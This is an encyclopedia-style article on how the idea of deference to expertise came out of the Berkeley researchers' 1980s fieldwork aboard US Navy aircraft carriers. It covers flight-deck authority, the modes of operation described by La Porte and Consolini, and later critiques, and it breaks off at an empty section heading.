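# Origins of deference to expertise in the Berkeley aircraft carrier studies

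## The Berkeley project and the work of a carrier flight deck

In the study of organizations, deference to expertise is the principle that decisions should go to whoever knows most about the problem at hand, whatever their rank. Writers on management usually present it as a trait of high-reliability organizations (HROs), which run hazardous technologies under pressure with very few serious failures. The principle comes largely from fieldwork that researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, did aboard US Navy aircraft carriers in the 1980s. They reported that authority followed skill more than rank during busy flight operations, although the official chain of command remained in place.

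The researchers went to sea because of a puzzle about accidents. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale University, had argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will sooner or later fail badly, however hard people try to prevent it. Perrow sorted systems by complexity and coupling, and later explained both with everyday examples in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*. A system is complex, in this sense, when its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody foresaw. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex, but an assembly line is not, because a breakdown in the middle will not interact in some surprising way with a breakdown near the end.

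A tightly coupled system has little slack. Its steps come in a fixed order and cannot be delayed, and substitutes are hard to find, so a failure in one part spreads before anyone can contain it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because somebody can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or withdraw a bad decision. A dam is easy to understand but tightly coupled, so when one part gives way the rest tends to follow.

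Perrow worried about systems with both properties, in which two or more small failures can combine, confuse the operators and spread through the whole system. The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania came from four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of the four alone. Perrow called such an event a normal accident because it is to be expected from the system's design, even though it may be very rare.

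Perrow's theory implied that tightly coupled systems need central control, because events move fast and only the top of the organization sees the whole system. But when a system is also complex, the people close to the equipment need to make decisions, because only they can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Perrow doubted that one organization could be centralized and decentralized at once. An organization could avoid this dilemma by changing its pattern of authority as conditions changed, which is roughly what the Berkeley team came to think it had seen.

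They started from a simpler observation, that some organizations ran hazardous, fast-moving technologies every day and hardly ever had the disaster that the theory led one to expect. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, named three: the air traffic control system, the Pacific Gas and Electric Company's electricity grid, and flight operations aboard Navy carriers. The carriers were the hardest case. Civil air traffic controllers keep aircraft miles apart, and Perrow himself thought that separation rules had loosened the coupling of that system. The carriers had no such safety margin, and their young crews turned over constantly.

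### The fieldwork

Todd La Porte was a political scientist who had flown attack aircraft for the Marine Corps. Karlene Roberts was an organizational psychologist in Berkeley's business school who until then had mostly studied job attitudes. Gene Rochlin had earned a doctorate in physics at Chicago in 1966 and, according to the web page *Gene I. Rochlin*, retrained in political science in the mid-1970s. Karl Weick, an organizational theorist then at the University of Texas, soon joined them, and so did Paul Schulman, a scholar of public administration at Mills College.

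Roberts described how the project began in *An interview with Karlene Roberts* (Bourrier, 2005). Walking back from a faculty lunch, she and La Porte found they were both interested in "exotic" organizations and that between them they had contacts in all three. One of Roberts's contacts was the commanding officer of USS Carl Vinson, a nuclear-powered carrier. The captain suggested a meeting of people from the ship, the utility and the aviation agency, and it was held aboard the Vinson. At the end, the captain said the crew knew very well how to run the ship but had neither the time nor the inclination to write it down, and invited the academics to come to sea and do it for them.

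Roberts went first, joining the ship in Japan and leaving it in the Philippines. The Navy did not yet let women serve on combat vessels, and in an oral history, *Karlene Roberts Interview* (2023), Roberts remembered being the only woman among some 6,000 men. La Porte and Rochlin followed months later. For the first three or four years they took no graduate students aboard. The team also spent months looking for a name for the project, with help from outside consultants, including Perrow.

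By 1987 the researchers had followed two carriers, the Vinson and USS Enterprise, under a total of four captains. They had watched both ships through their training off California and across the Pacific into the South China Sea. Roberts had also observed the first sea trials of a third carrier, USS Theodore Roosevelt. Rochlin and colleagues noted that a strong captain can change a ship's character and the way it operates, but with four captains in the study, what the researchers saw is unlikely to be one commander's personal style. However, both of the ships they followed at length sailed from the West Coast, and Rochlin and colleagues also noted that requirements differ between the Atlantic and the Pacific.

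The team published little about its methods. *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011) reprints the best short account, a 1988 passage by Roberts. Three senior researchers went to sea for five to ten days at a time over three years. They split up around the ship to reduce individual bias, so that one might work the deck while another watched the bridge and a third sat in the tower. Every few hours, when the pace allowed, they typed their field notes into computers.

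The researchers talked to people constantly but did not rely on questionnaires. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts explained that formal interviews and surveys require a researcher to know the basics of what is going on already, and nobody outside the Navy had written those down. In the 1988 passage, Roberts described the team as "learning jobs" on the ships. Rochlin later described their role more narrowly in *How to Hunt a Very Reliable Organization* (2011), writing that the work was as intimate as participant observation but that the sites were too complex and dangerous for the researchers to take part.

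That closeness had drawbacks. The researchers were guests, and Roberts recalled running around the ship after cameras that visiting taxpayers had mislaid, in exchange for the chance to do interviews. The researchers published their 1987 article in the Navy's own journal, the *Naval War College Review*, and addressed it to "our gracious host, the Navy community". Perrow later questioned whether the team had kept enough distance, according to Bourrier's *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (2011).

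The study's design also had limits. The team picked organizations that already looked reliable and did not set out to test a larger sample. It had no matched group of carriers with poor records, so it could not check whether badly run ships handled authority differently. The 1987 article does not count how many decisions were made by a captain, a chief or a sailor on the deck. Its statements about authority rest on what experienced observers saw and on what officers and crew told them. The team was open about this, and wrote that its limited exposure had not given it a comprehensive overview.

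### Ranks and jobs

A carrier at sea combines two organizations, the ship's company and the air wing. The ship's company runs the vessel and its deck. The air wing brings the aircraft and pilots, and its squadrons train ashore under separate commands. Everyone in both organizations has a rank in a single steep hierarchy. Every commissioned officer outranks every enlisted member. Among the enlisted, chief petty officers (chiefs) hold the highest pay grades, petty officers the middle ones and ordinary seamen the lowest.

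The captain commands the ship from the bridge. An officer called the air boss is in charge of the flight deck and the aircraft close to the ship. The air boss works in Primary Flight Control, which sailors call the tower, a lookout room high in the superstructure.

The aircraft handling officer decides where each aircraft stands and in what order it moves, which the Navy calls spotting the deck. The officer works in Flight Deck Control over a scale model of the deck. One of the Berkeley researchers tried spotting on the model and jammed the aircraft together so tightly that, on the real deck, the crew would have had to push one over the side to move the others. The first crew of one new carrier also could not spot the deck effectively, partly because the builders had set the model at right angles to the real deck.

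The landing signal officer, who is also a carrier pilot, stands on a platform beside the landing area and judges each approach by eye.

Chiefs often spend many years in a single trade, such as arresting gear or aircraft handling, and move between similar ships in the fleet. Officers change jobs much faster. A lieutenant may therefore have to learn the details of a job from a lower-ranking chief who has been doing it since the lieutenant was at school. Rochlin and colleagues reserved the word "expertise" for this kind of skill, built up over years of practice in a small range of tasks, and cited experienced pilots and senior chiefs as examples. They thought that most officers reached at best the stage below expertise in any one assignment.

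The deck crew are the petty officers and seamen who fuel, arm, chain down, direct and launch the aircraft. Many are about twenty years old. One senior officer told the researchers that half of them had never seen an airplane up close before.

### One recovery, step by step

A recovery is the landing of aircraft on the carrier. The landing strip is far too short for a jet to stop on its own brakes, so a wire stretched across the deck stops each aircraft. Each wire runs to an arresting-gear engine below, which is a brake despite its name. It lets the wire out against resistance until the aircraft stops.

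How much resistance the engine should give depends on the aircraft. An aircraft's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, and the gear has to absorb nearly all of it over a short run. If the crew set the engine for too heavy an aircraft, the wire can tear the hook out of the tail. If they set it for too light a one, the aircraft keeps rolling and may end up, in the article's word, "trickling" over the end of the deck into the sea.

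The crew identify the aircraft while it is still in the air and work out the engine setting from the weight and speed they expect for its type. All four engines on these ships need the right setting before every landing because nobody can be sure which wire the hook will catch. The engines sit in different compartments, and a separate team sets each one by hand. People in the tower and on the landing signal officer's platform then repeat the settings, while as many as a dozen listeners around the ship follow the exchange over the communications net.

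This talk at first sounded like chatter to the researchers. After a while they noticed that experienced crew members were barely listening to the words. The crew members were listening for something that did not fit, and reacted almost at once when they heard it.

Meanwhile the deck crew have to move the previous aircraft, which has just stopped with its hook still on the wire. The crew free the hook, a director waves the pilot out of the landing area toward a spot that fits the handling officer's plan, and the wire runs back into position. If anything is still in the way, the next aircraft cannot land.

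By now that aircraft is on its final approach. The pilot steers by a lens beside the strip whose lights show whether the approach is too high or too low, while the landing signal officer watches and gives corrections by radio. If the approach looks wrong or the deck is not ready, the officer sends the pilot around again. Otherwise, the pilot pushes the throttle forward when the wheels hit the deck, to have enough speed to take off again if the hook misses every wire. If the hook catches, the aircraft stops within a few seconds and the crew begin again.

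Roberts told Bourrier that the interval between aircraft was 48 to 60 seconds for both launches and landings. On a heavy day, the crews made 600 to 1,000 engine settings, which works out to 150 to 250 landings.

Perrow lists shared connections, through which a single fault can disable several parts at once, as one mark of a complex system. The arresting engines avoid one such connection because each of the four has its own compartment and team, so a mistake by one team does not affect the other three settings. A mistake common to all four can come only from the tower, where the Navy has added further checks.

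It seems to work, though the figures are weaker evidence of this than they might appear. In April 1987, with the researchers aboard, the Enterprise made its 250,000th arrested landing, which amounts to about a million engine settings, and had no record of a reportable setting error that had led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced chiefs and air boatswains, who are specialists in flight-deck work, put the number of serious errors in the whole fleet at perhaps six or seven in twenty years, from which the team estimated a rate of about one in a million settings. At that rate the Enterprise should have had about one, so its clean record could easily be luck and does not show that it was better than other carriers. Crews also did not record wrong settings that somebody caught in time, so these numbers cannot show how often the dozen listeners saved an aircraft.

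The sequence leaves little time to ask permission. A young sailor might see a loose tool in the landing area, or a wire that has not run back properly, when the next aircraft is twenty seconds away. The captain is on the bridge and cannot see the problem. A report passed up through a petty officer, a chief and an officer would reach the air boss only after the aircraft had landed, so the rules let even the lowest-ranking person on the deck stop flight operations immediately.

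## What the 1987 article reported about rank and authority

Rochlin and colleagues describe the sailor's right to stop flight operations in a four-paragraph passage headed "Authority Overlays". Most of their 1987 article is about how a crew whose members keep leaving can do such difficult work. Their answer also helps to explain why rank counted for less during flight operations than they had expected.

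### Self-design

The article's title calls the carrier a "self-designing" organization. Its crews had developed their procedures gradually through experience at sea, without an advance plan. In 1946 the Navy's carriers had straight decks and propeller aircraft that flew at about half the speed of sound. Over the following years the Navy introduced the angled deck, jets, the landing lens and radar control of the approach. The jets alone required new ways of launching, landing, parking, fueling and maintaining aircraft. Crews had no manual for fitting the new equipment into their existing procedures, and they could practice only at sea. They worked it out on the job and wrote little of it down.

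Rochlin and colleagues thought that by the 1980s probably nobody in the Navy knew all the tasks and how they depended on each other. An effort to install a computer system called ZOG aboard the Vinson had made this obvious. The system would have worked as intended only if somebody had entered almost everything there was to know about running the ship, which in hindsight was nearly impossible.

Navy manuals describe individual tasks in great detail but rarely explain how the tasks fit together. The researchers thought of the written guidelines as a book of historical errors, which warned crews off actions that had once ended badly but gave little help with doing the job well. One senior chief said that you have to know the written rules, but "it rarely helps when you really need it". Even ships of the same class differed in equipment and habits, so the only reliable guide to how a ship worked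 was the ship in operation.

Knowledge of this kind fades when a crew stops practicing. Before each deployment, a carrier's crew trains in a period called a workup, spending many weeks handling single aircraft and many more handling them at gradually closer intervals. On one carrier the team followed, the Navy had cut two weeks from the workup to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding ocean exercise. The researchers could see that the risks to people and equipment had increased. This is only one case, and it rests on the researchers' observation rather than measurement, but it fits the argument well.

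The Soviet Navy was then fitting out a large carrier. It had a more rigid structure and gave its enlisted sailors much less training on the job. Rochlin and colleagues also predicted that the Soviet Navy would need several workups of two or three years each to come near Western performance, and would lose lives along the way. This forecast shows how much the researchers thought a crew had to learn at sea, but it is not evidence that they were right.

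Under self-design, if nobody can write the whole job down, a senior officer cannot know all of it either. The officer's orders may therefore be wrong in ways that only the people doing the work can see.

### Turnover and dependence on chiefs

About half of a carrier's officers leave every year, and almost the whole crew turns over in about forty months. The Navy does not match tours of duty to sailing schedules, so newcomers take over critical jobs in the middle of a deployment. It also trains its officers as generalists, so many are new to the job as well as to the ship. A lieutenant commander, an officer of middle rank, may be trying to master one job, train the juniors and prepare for the next job at once. Those who have just arrived rarely have more than a few weeks to learn what the job requires on that ship.

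The chiefs make up for much of the experience lost to turnover. Rochlin and colleagues put them first among the ways know-how survives it, ahead of the experience that people bring from other carriers. They distinguish a chief's expertise from the proficiency that most officers reach at best. Even an officer with a special gift for a task may never perform it at sea again. The distinction comes from Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's book *Mind over Machine*, which describes five stages of skill: novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise. Proficient people recognize a situation and act on it without thinking through each step. Experts have moved past solving problems and act on intuition.

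People whose knowledge comes from experience often have little standing. Rochlin (1989), in *The Case for Experiential Knowledge*, described experienced workers in earlier factories, such as the man who could tell from the sound of a boiler that it was about to break down. Managers valued such people but gave them little power. In Rochlin's view, this did not matter much as long as there was time to pass their information up the hierarchy and a decision back down. A carrier recovering an aircraft every minute does not have that time, so a chief's knowledge can help only if the chief acts on it directly or the officer in charge is already in the habit of listening.

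The team thought turnover helped create this habit and, partly for that reason, made carriers more effective. An officer has to win the respect of senior enlisted specialists while learning the job from them. Constant training also keeps people from becoming complacent. Young officers arrive with new ideas while old chiefs argue for tradition, and at best this leads the crew to re-examine every detail, including standard procedures.

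The argument is plausible, but the researchers had no carrier with a stable crew for comparison. They also acknowledged that turnover had drawbacks, because new teams take time to form and useful improvements are often lost when the person who made them leaves. The other organizations in their study, the electricity grid and the air traffic control system, emphasized stable teams and long experience. High turnover therefore cannot be a general requirement for reliability, and the Navy may just have become good at coping with it.

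### Authority overlays

People usually planned and carried out flight operations as if the organization were "flat" and collegial, with few levels between top and bottom. The researchers had expected officers to give formal orders all day and sailors to salute and obey, and they often saw this too.

Planning the next day's flying shows how this works. The plan has to balance the mission against training, flight time, maintenance, weapons loading and the handling of aircraft on a crowded deck. People from many units argue over it in person and by telephone. Most officers resist demands that would compromise their own unit's safety or later performance, while asking for as much as they can get from everyone else. A maintenance officer might refuse to release an aircraft that needs work, for example, while pressing the deck crew to move another one into the hangar. A superior settles the matter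 by direct order only when the officers reach an impasse, which is rare.

This is bargaining rather than deference to a single person who knows best. Each officer understands one part of the problem and has an interest in defending it. The plan is sound if their argument brings all the parts together, so nobody needs to be the expert on the whole.

Rochlin and colleagues thought rank still mattered, and they called formal rank and hierarchy the "lubricant" that makes informal dealings work. In many civilian organizations, people compete for position and hold back information that might help a rival. On a ship, relative rank is largely stable and follows known rules, so an officer can presumably lose an argument or ask a chief for help without losing standing. Officers of the same rank do compete for good ratings, but each gains when the unit performs well. The researchers rarely saw anyone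 hoard information or undermine a colleague.

Part of this picture comes from interviews, in which people generally said that superiors seldom abused the fitness reports on which promotion depends. That may be right, but people whose careers depend on such reports might also be careful about what they tell visitors the captain has invited.

In an endnote, the researchers credited the term "overlays" to a senior Navy officer on an admiral's staff. The officer suggested thinking of the ship's various ways of organizing as overlays on the formal organization, used at different times depending on the task or circumstance. The formal hierarchy stays in place underneath. For example, a sailor may work for the aircraft maintenance department but belong to a squadron, which writes the sailor's evaluations. Many officers change roles repeatedly in one busy day of flying.

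The image of overlays is helpful, but the article has no list of them and no rule for when one gives way to another. The flat pattern also did not extend to the navigation bridge, which worked under more formal and traditional rules, although Roberts thought a right to halt like the one on the flight deck would be useful there too.

### Stopping an operation and directing it

The authority to halt flying depends on being in a position to see a danger and has little to do with expertise. It can look like the extreme case of deference to expertise because it lets the most junior person on the deck overrule everyone above. A sailor who sees a danger has both the right and the duty to stop flying, whether that sailor is a seaman in the first month at sea or a chief with twenty years of service. Superiors may later review or even criticize the decision, but they do not penalize a sailor for being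 wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right.

Rochlin and colleagues did not report that junior sailors could direct an operation by choosing what happens next, such as which aircraft lands first or where to move a damaged one. They also did not explain who decides when flying can start again after a halt.

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues explained well why the difference matters. They objected to a claim they found in later work on high-reliability organizations, that decisions in a crisis move to front-line workers who have the judgment to make them. Workers have sometimes prevented an accident by ignoring a procedure, but others have caused one by doing the same, and usually no one can tell which will happen until afterward. People who must improvise therefore need information about the whole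 system, unless its designers have separated the parts so well that a local decision cannot do harm elsewhere. For most emergencies, the usual solution is to work out a safe response centrally and train everyone to follow it.

The authority to halt passes this test because it does not extend to ordering anything riskier. Leveson and colleagues pointed out that low-level personnel on a carrier may abort a landing, which puts the aircraft in a safe state with respect to that hazard. Carriers also usually operate where there is little other traffic, so an aircraft that breaks off its approach is unlikely to meet another one. At busy airports, pilots have broken off a landing for good reason and come too close to an aircraft taking off on a perpendicular runway. Pilots there still need the right to break off a landing, but only a change to the runways or procedures can make it safe to use.

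This is convincing, and it makes the halt rule's success poor evidence that junior people could safely direct the work. A sailor can safely stop a landing without knowing how much fuel the other aircraft have or what the mission requires, but would need to know both to rearrange the landings.

Leveson and colleagues were less convincing when they wrote that carriers in peacetime face no conflict between safety and other goals. They reasoned that the ship can delay or cancel flying in bad weather without major consequences. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) repeated the point and added that the many options for delaying or diverting aircraft give the system slack.

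The Berkeley team had reported nearly the opposite, that carrier flying had the greatest tension between safety and operational efficiency of all the activities it studied. The shortened workup was a peacetime decision that saved money and raised risk. The ship also carries as many aircraft and spare parts as it can to maximize combat power, although a less crowded deck would be much less dangerous. Leveson and colleagues themselves noted elsewhere in their article that the Navy could reduce carrier accidents by landing aircraft more slowly and only in ideal conditions, but that combat training would suffer.

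The grounding of the Enterprise is another example. Rochlin and colleagues discussed a grounding that took place off San Diego, and they suspected that a difficult exercise, combining parts of two usually separate ones, had contributed to it. Dulac and colleagues, however, listed a grounding of that ship as a sign of how combat conditions affect performance.

Even in peacetime, a halt uses up training time and leaves the aircraft overhead to land with less fuel. A nervous twenty-year-old might therefore hesitate to call one, which is probably why the promise not to punish a mistaken halt is so important.

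The Berkeley researchers do not seem to have replied directly to the broader objection, that people at the front line may not know enough, but their 1987 article contains part of an answer. Most officers and a fair proportion of the senior enlisted men were familiar with several jobs besides their own and could have done them in an emergency. Many of them also listened to the same communications nets. They therefore knew more about the wider operation than their own posts required. This supports trusting an experienced chief, but it does little to justify trusting a new seaman.

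The article contains less about who directed the work. Its best example of junior officers making important decisions is the Combat Direction Center, the room where the crew directs combat. Relatively junior officers nominally made crucial decisions there, but they did so because the Navy had assigned them to the post, and senior officers supervised them closely even in calm periods. Other people, some of them elsewhere on the ship, were "just watching" and keeping track of the work. Rochlin and colleagues showed that officers depended on the chiefs and learned from them, but did not describe a case in which a chief took over a decision from an officer.

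Neither the phrase "deference to expertise" nor the word "migration" appears in the 1987 article. The researchers did write that authority and responsibilities "may shift in contingencies", and that a deployed carrier has to adapt to rapid changes in role and authority as the tactical situation changes. However, they did not give a full account of any such shift: what set it off, who took charge and how authority returned to the people who formally held it.

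## How authority shifted with the pace of operations

Four years after the first article, La Porte and Paula Consolini, one of the project's students, gave a much fuller account of such a shift in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991). They reported that the same people deferred to rank when work was slow, deferred to skill when it was busy, and followed a rehearsed drill in an emergency. The article covers the two carriers and the air traffic control system. The Office of Naval Research, a Navy agency, helped to pay for the work.

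La Porte and Consolini compared what they saw with what organization theory had led them to expect. According to a summary by the sociologist Richard Scott, complicated work goes with specialized jobs or highly trained workers, and work whose parts depend on each other needs more coordination. When work is uncertain, more of the decisions are left to the people doing it. La Porte and Consolini judged that the work on carriers and in control centers was complicated and interdependent, but that it involved little uncertainty because these organizations had studied their equipment so closely. For such work, the theory predicts a detailed division of labor under central command. They found this arrangement much of the time, but it loosened when the pace picked up.

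La Porte and Consolini's judgment about uncertainty can be reconciled with the 1987 article, which said that probably nobody in the Navy knew all the tasks on a carrier. Engineers may know exactly how an arresting engine behaves, while nobody can predict that one aircraft will come back short of fuel just as another breaks down in the landing area. La Porte and Consolini accepted that such surprises happened and used them to explain why authority shifted.

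### The three modes

The researchers saw the routine mode most often. It occurs when demand is low to moderate and covers ordinary servicing and keeping order. This work takes moderate skill, and mistakes do limited harm. Written procedures fit these jobs fairly well, and superiors can know much of what is going on. Officers command by rank, and people obey mainly because they fear punishment. La Porte and Consolini summed up the attitude as "Do what I tell you, don't negotiate!" and added that nobody valued feedback.

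The high-tempo mode appears when demand stays heavy. On a carrier, 70 of the air wing's 90 aircraft, of five different types, might fly missions from 10 a.m. to 1 a.m. The Navy can still specify many of the jobs in detail, but surprises may require quick adjustment, and superiors who are away from the work rarely understand enough to intervene with confidence. Under the organization's norms, they are therefore not supposed to interfere, and the people doing the work use a good deal of discretion.

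In this mode people follow whoever has the skill. The article's phrase "Hierarchical rank defers to the technical expertise" is close to "deference to expertise", the name later writers gave the principle. Chiefs "advise commanders, gently direct lieutenants, and cow ensigns". An ensign is the most junior commissioned officer and a commander is fairly senior, so the chief's manner depends on the officer's rank. Chiefs advise commanders but do not direct them, which suggests that rank still affects who decides even when it counts for least. People also want to hear how the work is going, and they negotiate, sometimes heatedly.

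The emergency mode begins with an unmistakable sign of serious danger. In a fire, the flight deck crew go to posts they already know. When the computers fail in an air traffic control center, the controllers have the aircraft circle while they sort out the problem. People carry out duties that the organization assigned in advance and that they have practiced in simulations. This teamwork is "in a sense scripted", as La Porte and Consolini put it, and presumably leaves little room for negotiation.

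A scripted response is different from deference to expertise. A sailor on a fire team handles the hose because the Navy assigned and drilled that job, even if somebody nearby knows more about fires. Experts may have written the drill, but they made their decisions long before the fire started. The emergency mode is much closer to the centrally planned responses that Leveson and colleagues described.

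### The return to hierarchy

La Porte and Consolini wrote in an endnote that when no drill covers an emergency, the people on the spot who have technical skill and personal presence take charge. Once the emergency is under control, "they revert to the directed mode".

This endnote is the article's most explicit statement that authority goes back to where it was, but it is weak evidence that authority on a carrier returns to rank. The main text uses the word "directed" for the scripted emergency response, so the endnote may only mean that people go back to the drill. The endnote also describes no event on a ship, and the research it cites includes studies of how communities respond to disasters and of risk management after the accident at Three Mile Island.

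The better evidence that authority returned to rank is indirect. The researchers saw the same people follow the bureaucratic pattern in slack times and the collegial one soon afterward, when the work became busy. Since this happened repeatedly, authority must have gone back to rank repeatedly. But the article describes the build-up of a busy period much more closely than its end, and it does not show an officer starting to give orders again or a chief going back to taking them.

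One captain's remarks suggest that the formal hierarchy never went away. On the bridge one night, the captain told the researchers how important it was to encourage the deck crew to report mistakes that could lead to real trouble. The captain then pointed down at the flight deck and told them about a petty officer who fired one of the catapults, which launch the aircraft. The captain had just sentenced him to three days in the ship's jail on bread and water for absence without leave. He had wanted to move his mother to another place before the exercise and had not asked permission. "I hated to do it," the captain said, but the crew had to have discipline.

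The captain saw the irony. The two demands are technically compatible, because leaving without permission is a breach of discipline and reporting a mistake is not. But the crew had to trust a captain who could also lock them up, and a sailor who had just put the wrong setting on an arresting engine might not be sure the officers would see the difference.

La Porte and Consolini recognized that military law and ordinary administrative duties stay in force while the crew work at high tempo, so they thought the two patterns of authority were likely to be in tension. This fits the Navy officer's image of an overlay better than the idea of a switch, because the crew add relations based on skill to those based on rank, which remain in place.

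Perrow doubted that one organization could be centralized and decentralized at once. Alternating between the two would not fully answer him, because a busy flight deck needs tight coordination and local judgment at the same time. An overlay comes closer, because the hierarchy keeps the plan and the assignment of posts in place while skilled people make adjustments within them. La Porte and Consolini noted that earlier writers had treated bureaucratic, professional and disaster-response organizations as separate types, and had hardly considered that the same people might work in all three ways.

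### A busy morning in air traffic control

The article's most detailed example of high tempo comes from air traffic control. A control center divides its airspace into sectors. Before 6:30 in the morning, one person can run a sector alone. By seven, a radar controller talks to the pilots while an associate keeps paper strips on each flight as a backup.

A screen next to the radar lists the flights that are in the sector or due within fifteen minutes, in columns of eleven. When the list runs into a third column, the radar controller may be handling 22 to 25 aircraft at once, perhaps for several hours. Aircraft also pass between the sector and three or four neighboring ones, as often as five or six times a minute.

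At about 9:30 a third controller, often a senior one, quietly joins the other two. Between ten and eleven the supervisor, who is responsible for five sectors, may be standing nearby with two or three more colleagues. These extra people warn of problems and make suggestions, usually as questions. Some of them may have been training or evaluating the controller they are now helping. If the weather is bad, another person takes over all communications except those with the aircraft. Almost all of this happens without orders. Controllers also tell the supervisor when a colleague seems to be in trouble.

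The controller in the seat remains responsible for the sector throughout, and people with more experience or formal authority help without taking over. The example is therefore good evidence that superiors hold back, but it does not show a decision moving from one person to another. Bourrier (1996), in *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants*, read the same account as a case of constant, overlapping management oversight. Both readings seem right, because a supervisor who asks whether the controller has noticed two converging aircraft is both helping and checking.

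Authority shifts to the most skilled people more clearly when the wind changes. When the wind around San Francisco swings from the northwest to the southeast, air traffic controllers have to reverse the flow of traffic. The airspace is often nearly full, and it serves three major airports, two large military bases and five smaller airfields. Controllers gather in small groups around the radar screens, trade advice and compare the traffic with the simulations they trained on for what they call the Southeast Plan. Supervisors keep their formal authority, but the most experienced controllers dominate the decisions, working within the plan that all the controllers have practiced.

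A traffic management coordinator in a more central position also helps the controllers on the floor by watching the flow over a much wider area and adjusting it before it can overload a sector. Local discretion is safer when somebody who can see the wider system limits the load. This partly answers the objection that people at the front line may not know enough, but it keeps part of the control central during the busiest hours.

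### Evidence from the carriers

Air traffic control is an imperfect comparison for a flight deck because it has wide safety margins and stable teams. The colleagues who gather around a busy sector are also mostly controllers, who know the job from doing it. The harder question on a carrier is whether a commissioned officer will follow an enlisted specialist whom the officer could have punished, and that can't be answered by studying a control center.

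La Porte and Consolini gave much less detail about the carriers themselves. They said in general terms that superiors do not interfere, and they remarked on how chiefs treat officers of different ranks. They also described a recovery, mainly to show how closely the jobs depend on each other.

During that recovery, everyone acts from an assigned post. For example, the pilot radios the amount of fuel left so the tower can work out the engine setting, and the handling officer controls up to 150 men on deck.

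The Navy gave these people authority over their decisions in advance by assigning them to their posts. Many of them are experts, and the captain leaves them alone, but a landing signal officer who sends a pilot around again has not taken over anyone else's decision. An example of decision migration would be an air boss letting a chief choose where to put a damaged aircraft because the chief knows more about moving it. The article describes no event of this kind on the carriers.

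The 1987 article also makes it doubtful that pace alone explains the pattern. Rochlin and colleagues described bargaining over the next day's flying, which nobody has to settle in seconds, and new officers depend on chiefs in slow weeks as well as busy ones. People may defer to skill whenever they need each other's knowledge, and a fast pace may only make that need more urgent. If so, the deference would be easiest to see during high-tempo operations, but the tempo would not be its cause.

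### Informal networks and expertise migration

In another 1989 paper, on naval flight operations, Rochlin gave what La Porte and Consolini called a complementary view, with more stress on informal organization. By Bourrier's summary, the paper argued that the crew had informal networks that were usually dormant and became active only when events were uncertain and moving fast. Nobody had written down how they worked, but people knew about them and rehearsed them extensively, and the formal hierarchy supported them.

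Sociologists had long studied informal arrangements at work, but mostly lasting ones among small groups. Rochlin's networks were temporary and had the approval of those in charge, which helps explain how skill could count for so much in a military organization without anyone seeming to rebel. It is less clear that the networks amount to deference to expertise, because a network can bring together people who each know part of the problem, as in the bargaining over the flying plan, without the most expert of them taking command.

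In *The Case for Experiential Knowledge*, Rochlin argued that people on carriers could interpret and integrate what was happening across the whole system mainly because of their carefully nurtured experience. Operators in the organizations that the team studied feared that more advanced equipment would erode this experience by taking away their spare capacity and the small errors that taught them how to avoid large ones. They would then lack the instinct they needed when an automated system failed. If they were right, an organization could end up with fewer experts even if it kept the habit of deferring to them.

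Bourrier's own fieldwork suggests that open recognition of skill is not essential everywhere. At a French nuclear power plant with an impressive safety record, managers gave little recognition to the craft of lower-ranking workers. The workers filled gaps in the written procedures, partly to show competence and keep some autonomy. Managers accepted this only tacitly, without the open support for skill that Rochlin described on the carriers. But Bourrier was studying maintenance, where people usually have more time to sort out a problem than a carrier crew has when recovering aircraft.

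*Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations* (Roberts, Stout and Halpern, 1994) examines decision making on two nuclear-powered carriers. According to the abstract, the way crews made decisions appeared to change often, and men at even the lowest levels could make important decisions. The paper offers a model to account for these changes, with factors that include technical complexity, high interdependence, rare events with catastrophic consequences, accountability, and salience (how much something stands out to the people involved).

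Such factors could have opposite effects on who makes a decision. Technical complexity might shift a decision down to a specialist, while the chance of losing the ship might lead a captain, who will have to answer for it, to take the decision back. Interdependence could have either effect, since the people closest to a problem see it first but may not see how their solution affects everyone else. Accountability could also make officers reluctant to delegate if they expect to be blamed for a subordinate's decision.

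The finding about the lowest levels is important, but it would be true even if men at the bottom had only the authority to call a halt. It does not by itself show that they directed the work, or that a superior gave up a decision because they knew more. Still, Roberts and colleagues listed "expertise migration" among the paper's keywords, so members of the team had a name for the pattern by 1994. The term is slightly odd, because in decision migration the decision moves to the people with the expertise.

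### When to switch

La Porte and Consolini did not explain how everyone knows when to change from one pattern of authority to another. Earlier theorists had written about "switching rules", which are rules for choosing a worker's next task. A carrier's crew would also need to know whose decisions to follow, and most of the crew would have to recognize the change at about the same time. La Porte and Consolini asked which signs of a rising load would be clear enough for the crew to do so.

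One such sign in the control center is a list of flights that runs into a third column, which everyone nearby can read. A fire or a computer failure is equally hard to miss. On a carrier the work comes in bursts. The crew might launch twelve to seventeen aircraft in about 25 minutes, wait about 45 minutes and then bring them back. The first launch or landing could serve as a signal to the people on deck. But trouble can also build up slowly, such as when one aircraft after another breaks down and the deck fills up, and then there is no obvious moment to switch. The researchers did not say whether authority moved with each burst or stayed with the skilled people through the whole fifteen-hour day.

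Even with a clear signal, the officer in charge might not act on it. La Porte and Consolini asked whether leaders who liked hierarchy would resist too long before turning to their subordinates for cooperation, and whether leaders who preferred a collegial style would weaken the order that a ship needs. They posed these as questions for research and gave no example of an officer who had switched late. A chief might wait for an order while the officer waits for a report, or some of the crew might already be following the chief while others still look to the officer. With aircraft landing about once a minute, two or three could land before the crew resolved the confusion.

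## From field observation to general principle

La Porte and Consolini left open how a crew knows when to switch from one pattern of authority to another. Later writers had less need to address this question because they turned what the researchers had observed during busy periods into general advice for organizations. That process took about fifteen years, and Karl Weick, who had joined the Berkeley project early, contributed to every step.

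### How the wording changed

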